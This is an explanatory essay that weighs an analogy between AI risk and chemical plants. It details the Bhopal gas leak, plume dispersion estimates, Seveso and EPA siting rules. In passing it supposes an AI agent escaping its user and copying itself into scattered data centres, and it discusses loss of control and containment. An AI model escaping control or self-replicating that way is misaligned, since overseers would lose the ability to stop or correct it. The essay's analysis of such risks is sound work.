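# Chemical Disasters Stay Near the Plant, AI Failures Need Not: What the Difference Does to the Chemical-Plant Analogy

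## Bhopal and the comparison of AI with chemical plants

The chemical-plant analogy compares the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with those of factories that make or store toxic substances. Chemical plants have a long record of accidents, and governments have passed many laws in response, which may hold lessons for a newer technology. The best-known accident happened in Bhopal, a city in central India, where a pesticide plant leaked gas on the night of 2–3 December 1984. The leak killed thousands of people, more than any other accident in the chemical industry. Those people were within a few kilometres of the plant, whereas a fault in an AI system can harm people on a different continent from the computers that run it. How much this difference weakens the analogy depends on what someone uses the analogy to argue.

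### The leak

The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary in which the American company Union Carbide held 50.9 per cent. It made an insecticide, Sevin, from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C into a vapour about twice as heavy as air. MIC also gives off a great deal of heat when it reacts with water. The tank that failed held 40 to 50 tonnes of MIC, according to *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987), an early reconstruction of the accident.

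Water got into that tank during the evening, probably from a hose workers were using to wash out pipes. Union Carbide has maintained that someone put it there on purpose, but numerous independent sources have disputed this, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005). The contents began to react, the heat sped up the reaction, and the pressure rose. At 11 p.m. the gauge read 10 pounds per square inch, above the recommended 2 to 3, but the staff assumed the gauge was faulty. Half an hour later workers noticed their eyes stinging. They found and reported a drip, which the supervisor decided to deal with after the tea break. By 12.40 a.m. the pressure was approaching 40 pounds per square inch. Five minutes later the concrete around the tank had cracked, the safety valves had given way, and gas was pouring from a vent 33 metres above the ground.

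The plant had defences against a leak, but almost none of them worked that night. Refrigeration slows the reaction, but managers had disconnected it months earlier, apparently to save electricity. The scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was down for maintenance. The flare tower, which burns the gas, was missing a section of pipe. Water sprays reached 12 to 15 metres, less than half the height of the vent. A nearly empty tank was available for the overflow, but nobody opened the valve to it. But Ayres and Rohatgi judged that even in good order, neither the scrubber nor the flare could have coped with a release of this size, because the designers had not planned for one.

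Most accounts put the release at around 40 tons. Broughton gives more than 40, Eckerman and Børsen give 43 in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, and *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, a 2025 review of the toxicology, gives about 40 over 90 minutes. *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* gives a much lower figure of 27 metric tons. Chemistry may explain some of the gap, since Ayres and Rohatgi estimated that about a third of the MIC turned into solid polymer inside the tank and only the rest boiled off. That would put the release at roughly 27 to 33 tonnes, and the higher figures look more like the amount in the tank than the amount that escaped.

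The city had very little warning. The control-room operator sounded the siren at 12.50 a.m., but it stopped after five minutes because company procedure was to switch the outside siren off to avoid alarming the neighbours. It resumed at full blast only at 2.30 a.m. according to Ayres and Rohatgi, or about 2 a.m. according to Eckerman and Børsen. By then, injured people were already arriving at the hospital. The plant manager heard about the leak at 1.45 a.m. from the city magistrate. Police telephoned the plant and learned nothing useful. Four buses that the company kept for evacuations never left the premises.

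Nobody inside the plant died. People in Bhopal woke up coughing and choking, and ran. Many ran downwind, which kept them in the gas. Ayres and Rohatgi thought that a loudspeaker truck telling people to cover their faces with a wet cloth, which gives some protection, would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives.

### How far the gas went and who was in its way

The vapour stayed close to the ground and drifted over the settlements around the plant. McCord, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term health and human capital effects of in utero exposure*, report that it spread over a radius of about 7 km and exposed more than half a million people. Public health officials used a smaller radius of 4.5 km. Both figures describe exposure rather than how far away people died, though the larger one gives a rough outer limit for deaths that night. Most people died much closer to the plant.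 Broughton places the majority of deaths in the slum next to it, and Eckerman and Børsen describe bodies filling the narrow streets of the Old Town and a whole group of people dead at the railway station near the plant.

Modelling of the cloud shows the same pattern. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1* reports concentrations above 25 parts per million in the worst zones, 8 to 19 in the next, 1.5 to 4 in the zone after that, and below 1 in the areas that the modellers classed as mildly affected. These figures are uncertain, because local weather records were too sparse for a precise model. But survivors' injuries follow the same order. An international medical commission that met in 1994 heard from people close to the factory who had very severe and lasting illness, from people who had been a little further away or had slept on an upper floor and were left slightly breathless, and from people on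 the slopes of the southern Old Town who had no remaining symptoms.

One study, by McCord and colleagues, finds signs of harm much further out. It compared people who were in the womb during the leak with those born earlier or later, and people near Bhopal with people far from it. Within 100 km, men born in 1985 reported cancer about eight times as often as the others, and the share of boys among births fell from 64 to 60 per cent in that year. If this held up, it would greatly change the usual picture, but the evidence is thin. Only 17 of the 7,031 men in the sample reported cancer. The birth figures come from women who were under 50 in 2015, so those who gave birth in the early 1980s were teenagers or barely older. The finding also concerns illness decades later, so it would not change the pattern of deaths in 1984.

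A dense squatter settlement stood right against the plant. According to Ayres and Rohatgi, the company built the plant on land that was then outside the city, and most of the squatters came afterwards for the chance of work and the water supply. The city extended its boundary in 1979 to include the site. In May 1984, seven months before the leak, the state's chief minister made Bhopal's illegal squatters legal owners.

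Officials could also have put the MIC unit elsewhere. The state government had set aside a zone southeast of the town for hazardous industry, chosen with the prevailing wind in mind, and it first directed the unit there. Eckerman and Børsen report that it then made an exception and let the company build on its existing site near the station. Broughton says planners had zoned that site for light industry and commerce.

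### The dead and the injured

The death counts differ by a factor of ten or more, and they come from people with different interests and different periods in view.

| Who stands behind the figure | Deaths | Injuries or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Rohatgi, writing in 1987 | At least 1,750, probably as many as 2,500 | 50,000 or more injured |
| Basis of Union Carbide's settlement with the Indian government, as Broughton reports it | 3,000 | 102,000 permanently disabled |
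| Official Indian figure of 1991, as Eckerman and Børsen report it | 3,928 | |
| Eckerman and Børsen themselves | Probably at least 8,000 in the first days | 100,000 to 200,000 with possible permanent injuries |
| Broughton, drawing on earlier reports | 3,800 at once; up to 10,000 in the first few days; 15,000 to 20,000 more over two decades | More than 500,000 exposed, on the Indian government's count |
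| Official compensation awards to October 2003, as Broughton reports them | Awards to 15,310 survivors of those killed | Awards to 554,895 injured people |
| McCord and colleagues, drawing on earlier research | Up to 30,000 | More than 500,000 exposed |

The death counts differ partly because they measure different things. A count of the first days and a count of premature deaths over twenty years can both be right, and the compensation figure counts claimants, so it does not translate directly into deaths. The records are also poor. Police disposed of bodies in a river without registering them, and researchers lost track of many residents who left the city and never came back. Money mattered as well, since Union Carbide's full and final settlement of $470 million rested partly on the disputed figure of 3,000 dead. The official numbers for the first days are probably too low, though it is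 hard to say by how much. Even by the lowest count, gas from one tank killed more than 1,700 people.

The site kept causing harm after the gas had gone. Union Carbide closed the plant without cleaning it up properly, and two decades later Broughton described toxic chemicals and heavy metals still leaking into the local aquifers. This contamination has lasted far longer than the gas did, but it has stayed in the ground and water around the plant.

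### The AI side of the comparison

The comparison concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The core of such a model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers as it processes enormous amounts of text and other data, and the final numbers determine how the model responds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, liken the weights to the connections between nerve cells. Anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it, for example by removing the developer's safeguards.

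Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. To serve everyone at once, a developer runs many instances of the model, called deployed copies. All copies of a version share the same weights. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall them afterwards.

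An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, often over a network. It might run a program, send an email or log in to someone else's server. An agent can therefore act on its own mistake, whereas a chatbot's bad advice needs a person to carry it out.

### Slow adoption and a single plant

Bhopal bears on a dispute about how fast AI's effects will arrive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will change the economy and society over decades, because developers first have to turn new methods into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work to use them. They point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so lightly that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. They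 compare AI to electricity, whose productivity gains took nearly forty years to show because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

Where mistakes could do serious harm, they expect adoption to go even more slowly because safety concerns and regulation hold it back. They think AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from its use rather than its development, and that this gives institutions time to adapt. They look first to the companies that build and deploy the systems to prevent accidents, usually under market pressure, with safety regulation where that pressure falls short.

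Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. One is a company so large that its failure hurts everybody, for example if its agent controls almost every consumer device and wipes out data on a huge scale. They think this is possible but regard the concentration of power as the bigger problem. Another is an agent that escapes from an obscure user and copies itself, which they treat as a question about whether AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

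Bhopal raises the question of whether slow adoption delays accidents as much as it delays productivity gains. Productivity gains add up across many workplaces, so they have to wait for most of them to change, but an accident can happen at just one. The Bhopal plant was a fairly minor producer of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the gas that escaped. Its peak output was about 1,000 tonnes, while Union Carbide made about 20,000 tonnes in the United States in 1980, and Bayer was making the chemical in West Germany and Belgium. The leak did not harm people living near those other plants. However, the disaster happened in an industry that had already spread through the economy by 1984. Chemists had first made MIC in 1888, and farmers across Asia used the pesticide made from it.

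### What people take from the case

Hendrycks and colleagues mention Bhopal when discussing how people might lose control of AI systems. They list safeguards from older dangerous technologies, including double-walled tanks at chemical plants and control rods in nuclear reactors, and write that better safeguards could have helped prevent Bhopal and Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986. They suggest that highly advanced AI may likewise need monitoring, containment and control measures that become stricter as the systems improve.

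Hendrycks and colleagues make only modest use of Bhopal. They believe one person could cause a loss of control by releasing one capable, unsafeguarded agent, but they base this on what the agent might do, such as copying itself into scattered data centres, and not on the disaster. They also don't want to apply all of chemical regulation to AI. Chemical and nuclear operators need a licence before they start, but they doubt that licensing would suit AI, where good practice can change every year. They propose making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses their systems to cause serious harm.

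Their example is a little awkward because the tanks at Bhopal were double-walled. A second wall does nothing about a reaction that starts inside the tank and sends gas out through the vent, so the case is better evidence for safeguards that fit the particular failure than for safeguards in general. Pairing Bhopal with Chernobyl also hides a difference. They describe Bhopal by its thousands of deaths and Chernobyl by radioactive contamination that crossed the Soviet border. They worry about AI accidents in which uncontrolled systems spread, and in that respect such accidents resemble Chernobyl more than Bhopal.

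One argument from the comparison with chemical plants is that AI could cause a catastrophe without being widely adopted. Gas from a single tank at Bhopal killed thousands of people in a night, and by analogy a single AI developer or user might do damage on that scale.

The argument from management is that ordinary regulation can handle AI hazards because it has handled chemical ones. Governments responded to toxic releases with inspections, safety duties and rules about where plants can be built, and the industry kept operating.

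A person can accept either argument and reject the other, and distance matters differently to each argument. Distinguishing three properties of a harm helps show how. A harm is geographically bounded if it falls below a dangerous level beyond some distance from its source. Reach is how many people, places or systems one failure can affect, regardless of the damage to each. Severity is how much damage the failure does to each person or system it affects.

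The gas leak at Bhopal did severe harm within a limited area. It killed people beside the plant, while others a few kilometres away had no lasting symptoms. The failure of Google's Gemini image generator was far-reaching but mild. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Google seemingly never tested it on historical figures before release. Anyone who used it, in any country, could get a badly wrong picture, but this did most of them very little harm.

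A disaster confined to the area around a plant can still reach many people. Half a million people breathed the gas at Bhopal because that many were within its range. After the accident, many writers in the Indian press called for such plants to be located on barren land far from any city, where the same leak would have been just as poisonous but would have reached hardly anyone.

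## Why a toxic release weakens with distance

A gas leak on barren land harms few people because gas thins out as it travels. By the time it reaches a distant town, each breath contains too little gas to do much damage. The distance needed for this depends on how much gas escapes, how poisonous it is and how the air is moving. Engineers can roughly estimate that distance with a short formula.

### From the leak to the endpoint

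A tank holds a fixed mass of gas, and the release ends when the tank is empty. The wind carries the gas away from the plant, and turbulence mixes it with clean air. The plume grows wider and taller, so the same mass fills a larger volume. The plume also loses material along the way. Chlorine reacts with soil, plants and damp surfaces, and sunlight breaks it apart, while droplets and dust settle on the ground.

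For a steady leak at ground level, this formula gives the concentration directly downwind, along the centreline of the plume:

C = Q / (π u σy σz)

- C is the concentration of the gas in the air at ground level, in milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³).
- Q is the rate at which gas escapes, in milligrams per second.
- π is the usual constant, about 3.14.
- u is the wind speed, in metres per second.
- σy ("sigma-y") measures how far the plume has spread sideways, in metres.
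- σz ("sigma-z") measures how far it has spread upwards, in metres.

The formula assumes that the gas follows a bell curve across the plume, densest in the middle, and the two sigmas are the standard deviations of that curve. They are the only terms that change with distance. Researchers have worked out from field measurements how fast they grow. Course notes from the University of Northern British Columbia give a widely used set of equations that Briggs proposed in 1973. Over open country in neutral air, typical of heavily overcast weather, the equations are σy = 0.08x / √(1 + 0.0001x) and σz = 0.06x / √(1 + 0.0015x), where x is the distance downwind in metres.

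To calculate a danger distance, regulators use a toxic endpoint, the airborne concentration that they take as the limit of serious harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets one for each toxic chemical covered by its accident rules, in an appendix to 40 CFR Part 68 that FindLaw reproduces. For chlorine it is 0.0087 milligrams per litre (8.7 mg/m³), or about 3 parts per million. This limit is cautious, since the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) reports that 1 to 3 parts per million irritates the nose mildly and that people can tolerate it for about an hour.

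Suppose a plant leaks chlorine at 1 kilogram per second into a wind of 3 metres per second. For the concentration to fall to 8.7 mg/m³, σy times σz has to reach about 12,200 square metres. On the Briggs curves, that happens about 2.5 km downwind. The table shows the concentration before and beyond that distance, with a calm night for comparison.

| Distance downwind | σy in neutral air | σz in neutral air | Chlorine, neutral air, wind 3 m/s | Chlorine, calm night, wind 1.5 m/s |
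|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8 m | 6 m | 2,400 mg/m³ | 34,000 mg/m³ |
| 1 km | 76 m | 38 m | 37 mg/m³ | 450 mg/m³ |
| 2.5 km | 179 m | 69 m | 8.6 mg/m³ | 104 mg/m³ |
| 5 km | 327 m | 103 m | 3.2 mg/m³ | 41 mg/m³ |
| 10 km | 566 m | 150 m | 1.3 mg/m³ | 19 mg/m³ |

In neutral air, the concentration 100 metres from the leak is about 820 parts per million. According to ATSDR, 430 parts per million kills within half an hour and 1,000 kills within a few minutes. A kilometre away, the concentration is 13 parts per million, enough to cause a headache and a sore throat. The plume is also narrow. At 2.5 km, someone 360 metres to one side of the centreline breathes about a seventh of the concentration in the middle, so running across the wind is much safer than running with it.

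A leak ten times as large extends the danger distance to about 13 km, rather than tenfold to 25 km. The plume spreads in both width and height as it travels, so the gas thins faster than the distance grows. If width and height both grew in proportion to distance, ten times the gas would reach only about three times as far. The actual increase is larger because the plume's height grows more and more slowly.

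The 13 km figure is less reliable than the first because the Briggs curves apply only between 100 metres and 10 km. For the same weather and a gas about as heavy as air, the distance tables in EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) give 2.3 km for the smaller leak and 8 to 11 km for the larger one, depending on how long it lasts.

The larger leak would also need a very large tank. Gas moving at 3 metres per second takes about 74 minutes to travel 13 km. In that time, a leak of 10 kilograms per second would release 44 tonnes, roughly what the tank at Bhopal held.

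The formula leaves out losses from reaction and settling, and it assumes that gas touching the ground bounces back into the air. *Gaussian Plume Model and Dispersion Coefficients* (Cimbala, 2014) also gives a version in which the ground absorbs the gas. That halves the concentration at ground level and cuts the danger distance for the smaller leak from 2.5 km to about 1.6 km.

### Calm nights and heavy gases

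On a clear, calm night the ground cools the air just above it. The cooled air is too heavy to rise, which suppresses turbulence and keeps a plume thin and concentrated. Meteorologists grade the stability of the air from A, the most turbulent, to F, the least. In class F air with a wind of 1.5 metres per second, the chlorine concentration at 2.5 km is twelve times as high as in the worked example. The slower wind accounts for a factor of two and the weaker mixing for a factor of six.

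At 10 km, the limit of the Briggs curves, the calm-night concentration is still more than twice the endpoint. Extending the curves further puts the danger distance at about 24 km, but that estimate is not very reliable because the gas would need more than four hours to get there, and the leak would have to continue and the weather stay the same throughout. EPA's general tables give 7.4 km for a ten-minute leak at the same rate and 14 km for an hour-long one.

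The formula also assumes that the gas drifts with the air, but chlorine is about two and a half times as heavy as air, so at first it sinks, spreads along the ground and flows into low places. The formula fits chlorine well only after a good deal of mixing, so near the leak engineers need models built for dense gases. EPA has a separate table for chlorine, based on assumptions it considers more realistic than those in its general tables. For the 1-kilogram leak on a calm night, the table gives a distance of about 4 km in open country and under 2 km where buildings or trees break up the flow.

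So estimates for the same leak on the same kind of night range from under 2 km to 24 km. The methods agree much better on how distance grows with the size of the leak. In EPA's chlorine table, leaks of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pounds per minute reach 2.2, 6.6 and 20 miles in open country, so each tenfold increase roughly triples the distance. Tripling a circle's radius multiplies its area by nine, so the land that might be in danger grows almost as fast as the leak.

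### The US worst-case calculation

American plants that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical have to calculate how far a worst-case release would be dangerous. EPA fixes most of the assumptions so that results from different plants are comparable:

1. The plant takes the largest quantity in any single vessel or pipe. It can use a lower figure than full capacity if written procedures limit how much the vessel holds. The cause and probability of the accident don't matter.
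2. It assumes that a gas all escapes within ten minutes. A liquid spills at once into a pool one centimetre deep, or fills the dyke around the tank, and then evaporates.
3. It assumes a release at ground level, a wind of 1.5 metres per second and class F air, unless it can show that its local weather is never that still.
4. It looks up the distance to the toxic endpoint in EPA's tables, or runs another suitable model.
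5. It draws a circle of that radius around the equipment, as EPA's *Does the distance to endpoint start at the process or stationary source* explains. A real plume would cover only a thin slice of the circle, but nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow.

In its worst-case scenario, the plant can include the effect of passive barriers such as an enclosure or a dyke, which need nobody to operate them. It can't include scrubbers, flares or water sprays, which were among the defences that failed at Bhopal.

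The endpoints in EPA's list range from 0.00025 milligrams per litre for chloromethyl ether to 0.82 for methyl chloride, more than 3,000 times as much. Methyl isocyanate's endpoint is 0.0012, a seventh of chlorine's, so people need to be further from a methyl isocyanate leak than from a chlorine leak.

Under these assumptions, the estimated distance for a vessel holding 150,000 pounds (68 tonnes) of chlorine is 25 miles (40 km) in open country. EPA's tables stop there, and its calculation tool, RMP\*Comp, reports anything longer as 25 miles. According to EPA's *Minimum and Maximum Distance to Endpoint*, the rule itself sets no maximum. Another common model, ALOHA, stops at 6 miles. These cut-offs are software limits, and gas can still be harmful beyond them.

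EPA acknowledges that its estimates of long distances are rough. Almost no measurements exist at 25 miles, most data come from well under 10, and wind and atmospheric stability rarely stay constant that far. In one EPA example, a rural release of 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide, EPA's table gives a distance of 3.6 miles, while two other models give 2.2 and 2.7 miles on the same assumptions. EPA considers the worst-case figures useful for comparing plants but urges communities not to base emergency plans on them, recommending that they plan for a more likely accident in more typical weather.

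The blast from an explosion also weakens with distance, and faster. EPA's endpoint for explosions is a pressure of 1 pound per square inch above normal, which can shatter windows and partly demolish houses. The distance at which the blast falls to that pressure grows with the cube root of the quantity of fuel, so ten times as much fuel carries the blast about twice as far. By EPA's figures, exploding 50,000 pounds of propane produces that pressure 0.3 miles away, and exploding 2 million pounds produces it 1 mile away.

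### What has to hold for distance to protect people

The harm from a toxic release is limited to the area around its source for three reasons. First, a tank holds a finite quantity of gas, which caps the harm it can do, whereas a virus multiplies in the people it infects. Second, the gas becomes dilute as it spreads. By contrast, a copy of an AI model's weights on another continent is as complete as the original. Third, the gas does little harm below some dose, so it eventually becomes dilute enough to ignore.

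The last condition is the least secure. EPA's endpoints are based on serious injury from short exposures, which makes sense for a gas such as chlorine that burns the lungs. But ethylene oxide, which hospitals use to sterilise equipment, can also cause cancer by damaging DNA. For chemicals like this, regulators often assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, so that no dose is completely safe. The assumption is hard to test at low doses because the extra cases are too few to distinguish from other cancers. If the assumption is right, some risk of cancer extends beyond the 3.6-mile circle in EPA's example, which marks roughly where immediate poisoning stops being serious.

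Each person's risk still falls greatly with distance. In the neutral air of the worked example, someone 10 km downwind breathes about a thirtieth of the concentration at 1 km and, assuming risk is proportional to exposure, runs about a thirtieth of the added risk. For a single leak lasting minutes, that added risk is likely to be very small.

Although each person's dose falls with distance, the plume also widens and covers more people, so their combined dose can be larger further out. Suppose that people are spread evenly across the countryside and that none of the gas drops out. By the plume formula, those between 1 and 10 km downwind would together inhale about twice as much as those between 100 metres and 1 km. If risk is proportional to dose, about two-thirds of the resulting cancers within 10 km would occur in the outer stretch, among people whose individual risk was low.

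So for a substance with no safe dose, distance limits how severe the harm is much better than it limits how far the harm reaches. Regulators can still draw a boundary, but they have to choose what level of risk to accept, and a stricter choice moves the boundary outwards. This matters less for a brief gas leak than for pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things, where the buildup can also undo the dilution.

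## How siting rules, buffer zones and evacuation use distance

Once regulators know how far from a plant a leak would be dangerous, they can keep homes out of that area. If people already live there, officials can plan how to warn them and whether to evacuate them or send them indoors. European law on the subject goes back to an accident in Italy, where officials mapped the danger area only after the poison had landed.

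### The zones at Seveso

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a small chemical works in Meda, about 20 km north of Milan. Workers had stopped a batch before it was finished because Italian law required the plant to close for the weekend. Heat in the reactor wall then set off a runaway reaction. A relief valve opened, and about six tonnes of chemicals escaped and settled over 18 square kilometres, affecting the neighbouring town of Seveso most. The chemicals included 15 to 30 kg of TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin that lasts for years in soil.

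The cloud killed nobody outright, but about 3,300 animals, mostly poultry and rabbits, were dead by the end of the month. Doctors soon identified 193 cases of chloracne, a disfiguring skin disease. The company took at least a week to announce that dioxin had escaped, and the evacuation did not begin until 15 days after the accident. Officials divided the area into three zones based on measurements of the dioxin TCDD in the soil.

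| Zone | TCDD per square metre of soil | Residents | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (110 hectares) | Over 50 micrograms | About 740 | Moved everyone out, then demolished the buildings and removed the top 25 cm of soil |
| B (260 hectares) | 5 to 50 micrograms | 4,737 | Let people stay but warned them off local produce, and took pregnant women and children under 12 elsewhere during the day |
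| R | Under 5 micrograms | 31,800 | Warned people not to eat local food |

The zones could reduce people's later exposure through touch and food, but they came too late to reduce what people had already breathed in. Later studies found more deaths than expected from blood and lymphatic cancers in zones A and B, particularly among women. The numbers of these deaths are small, and overall death rates in the area have not consistently risen.

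### What European law requires

The European Community's first Seveso Directive, passed in 1982, had no rule about building near plants. The 1996 version added one in response to two disasters in 1984, Bhopal and a gas explosion in Mexico City. The explosion killed hundreds of people living beside a fuel depot.

The current EU rule is Article 13 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually known as Seveso III. It requires governments to control where new hazardous plants go, how existing ones change, and what anyone builds nearby. In the long term, governments must also maintain "appropriate safety distances" between these plants and homes, public buildings and recreational areas. The land in between is a buffer zone. For major roads and railways, governments have to keep these distances only "as far as possible".

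Article 13 lets each country choose how to calculate the distances and gives no figure in metres. For existing plants, it calls for extra technical measures so that the risk doesn't grow, but it doesn't require anyone to demolish homes that already stand too close. It also requires planners to have technical advice on the risk when they make a decision.

### Two ways to draw a zone

To set a consequence-based zone, planners assume that a chosen accident happens, calculate how far the harm would extend, and restrict building within that distance. The American worst-case circle works this way, with the toxic endpoint as the limit. France used a similar method until 2003. Its inner zone covered the area where the chosen accident would kill at least 1 per cent of the people exposed, and its outer zone covered the area where it would cause irreversible injuries.

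A risk-based zone also takes into account how likely the accident is. For each point on the map, analysts multiply three numbers:

yearly risk of death = leaks per year × chance that the wind carries the gas there × chance that the gas kills a person there

Suppose a plant has a large leak once in 10,000 years, the wind blows towards a certain house a tenth of the time, and the gas would kill one in ten people at that distance. The yearly risk of death at the house from such a leak is one in a million. Analysts add up the risks from every accident they consider credible, then join points of equal risk into a contour, as a map joins points of equal height.

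Only risk-based zones give operators credit for making accidents less likely. If an operator fits better valves and makes a leak ten times rarer, the risk contour moves towards the plant, but the consequence-based zone stays the same. A smaller tank shrinks both zones. Risk-based zones depend on estimates of how often rare failures happen, and there are few records to base those estimates on. Consequence-based zones are easier to check, but they depend heavily on which accident the planners choose. Neither method helps if planners leave out the accident that eventually happens, as the designers at Bhopal did.

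Ireland bases its siting advice on risk. Its Health and Safety Authority (HSA) sets a consultation distance around each hazardous site, and planners must take safety advice before allowing new building within that radius. According to HSA's *Land Use Planning*, the standard advice depends on which of three risk zones the development is in and which of four types it belongs to.

| Zone | Yearly risk of death at the outer edge | Workplaces | Homes and other general public use | Buildings for vulnerable people, such as schools and care homes | Very large or sensitive developments |
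|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | 1 in 100,000 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Middle | 1 in 1 million | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Outer | 1 in 10 million | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

Workers can be closer to the plant than residents because they are usually healthy adults with training and an emergency plan, and they go home at night. Children and hospital patients are harder to move and often more sensitive to the gas. The HSA advises the local planning authority, which makes the decision.

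The Netherlands sets a legal limit of one in a million on the yearly risk of dying in a chemical plant accident at new homes, schools and hospitals. For less sensitive buildings, such as small offices, the same figure is a target that local authorities can depart from if they give reasons. Someone who lived for 80 years where the risk is exactly at this limit would have about a 1 in 12,500 chance of dying in such an accident.

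A limit on each person's risk is the same whether ten people live at the line or ten thousand, so regulators also look at societal risk, the chance that one accident kills many people. The HSA expects societal risk to decide many cases that involve large crowds. The Dutch rules of 2004 included a guideline that an accident killing ten or more people should happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one killing a hundred or more no more than once in 10 million years, so an accident with ten times as many deaths should be a hundred times rarer. In the terms used for Bhopal, the individual limit deals with severity at a given place, while the societal guideline deals with reach.

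Zones are much easier to enforce on empty land. In 2001 an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse killed about 30 people and damaged homes across the city, which had grown around the factory. France responded in 2003 with a law that lets the authorities restrict building near the most dangerous plants and, in the most exposed areas, buy people's homes, by compulsion if necessary. Plans made under the law also take probability into account, so France now combines the two methods.

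### The United States calculates distances but leaves siting to local government

No U.S. federal law sets a minimum distance between chemical plants and homes. Cities and counties decide what people can build, and their rules vary widely. Federal law mainly covers preventing leaks, preparing for them and informing the public.

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, after Bhopal and a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. The act set up local committees of officials, emergency services, companies and residents to write emergency plans. Plants have to tell these committees about large stocks of especially dangerous chemicals and report serious releases immediately.

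EPA's Risk Management Program followed in the 1990s and now covers roughly 12,000 facilities. Their operators must do the worst-case calculation and also model a more realistic alternative release. EPA's *Methods to identify affected populations* explains that they must estimate how many residents live within each danger distance, and that they can use census figures to do so. The law doesn't require anyone to move if the estimate is high.

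Cheap land beside a plant can attract people with little money unless zoning keeps them out. House prices usually rise with distance from hazardous plants, according to an EPA impact analysis from February 2016. Carroll and colleagues (1996) found that prices in the two towns nearest the Pepcon plant in Nevada fell by 17.6 per cent after it exploded in 1988. They rose by 38 per cent after the company announced that it would rebuild more than 100 miles away.

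If nearby homes can't be moved, a plant can shrink its danger distance by storing less of a chemical or replacing it. About half the water-treatment systems originally under EPA's programme had stopped using chlorine by 2016, which took them out of the programme. Construction costs in EPA's examples ranged from $650,000 to $13 million. Converting a refinery unit from hydrogen fluoride, a very toxic gas, to sulphuric acid cost about $50 million.

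### The 2024 rule and the proposal to cut it back

EPA tightened the programme in 2024 with the Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention rule. It required some existing plants to study safer technologies and, in certain cases, to adopt practicable ones. Plants also had to hire independent auditors after an accident, plan for floods and power cuts, and work with local responders on a system for alerting residents. The siting review in a plant's hazard assessment had to consider nearby homes, schools and hospitals, but it gives EPA no authority over where plants or houses are built.

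In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to undo much of this. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) summarises the main changes. Existing plants would no longer have to study safer technologies, though new ones would. EPA would remove or weaken the requirements for audits and community alerts. It would also remove the map from its public database, so residents would have to search by county or facility name, which is harder for people who don't know a facility exists.

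EPA argues that it lacks specific data showing that the existing requirements reduce accidental releases, and it puts the savings at about $240 million a year. The data are indeed missing. In 2016, when EPA wanted stricter rules, it acknowledged in its own analysis that it couldn't estimate how much each provision would help. But counting releases is the wrong way to judge an alert system, which can save lives without preventing any leaks. It is also a weak test of rules against very rare catastrophes, because we would expect ten years without one whether or not the rules worked.

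The comment period closed on 11 May 2026. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The 2024 rule stands until then, but several of its duties don't begin until May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, so EPA may remove them before they take effect.

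### Where the figure of 177 million comes from

Opponents of the proposal often cite the number of people at risk. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment* (2026), which a dozen health and environmental groups submitted to EPA, puts more than 177 million Americans, "nearly half the U.S. population", in a worst-case zone. That is slightly more than half of the 331 million people in the census figure the comments cite.

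In 2016, EPA combined the plants' own worst-case distances with population maps and estimated that about 177 million people lived within those distances. For the more realistic alternative releases, the estimate was about 40 million. These estimates are now ten years old, and some plants have since closed, opened or changed what they store.

The circle around a plant marks where people could be in danger but doesn't show how likely that is. Even in a worst-case release, the plume would cover only a thin slice of the circle. For example, a chlorine leak of 1 kilogram per second is dangerous to 2.5 km in neutral air. By the plume formula, the strip where the concentration exceeds the toxic endpoint covers about half a square kilometre, while the circle covers nearly 20. If people lived evenly across the circle, about one resident in forty would be in the strip. A shifting wind or a heavy gas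 spreading sideways would raise that share, but the plume would still cover far less than the whole circle.

Still, a fortieth of the people in range can be enough for a disaster when the population is large. Earthjustice quotes a local news report on a Philadelphia refinery's worst-case plan, in which hydrogen fluoride could have travelled more than 7 miles, with over a million people in range. When the refinery exploded in 2019, many people nearby had no idea of the danger. The circle is a reasonable guide to who should know about a plant and have a plan, but it doesn't reliably predict how many people an accident would hurt.

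### Leaving or staying indoors

People near a leaking plant may have only minutes to evacuate. Gas moving at 3 metres per second travels 1 km in under six minutes and 2.5 km in about 14. If the plant takes five minutes to recognise the leak and call the authorities, and they take another five to send an alert, the gas will already have passed the people at 1 km. Those at 2.5 km will have about four minutes to wake up, understand the message, collect their children and leave.

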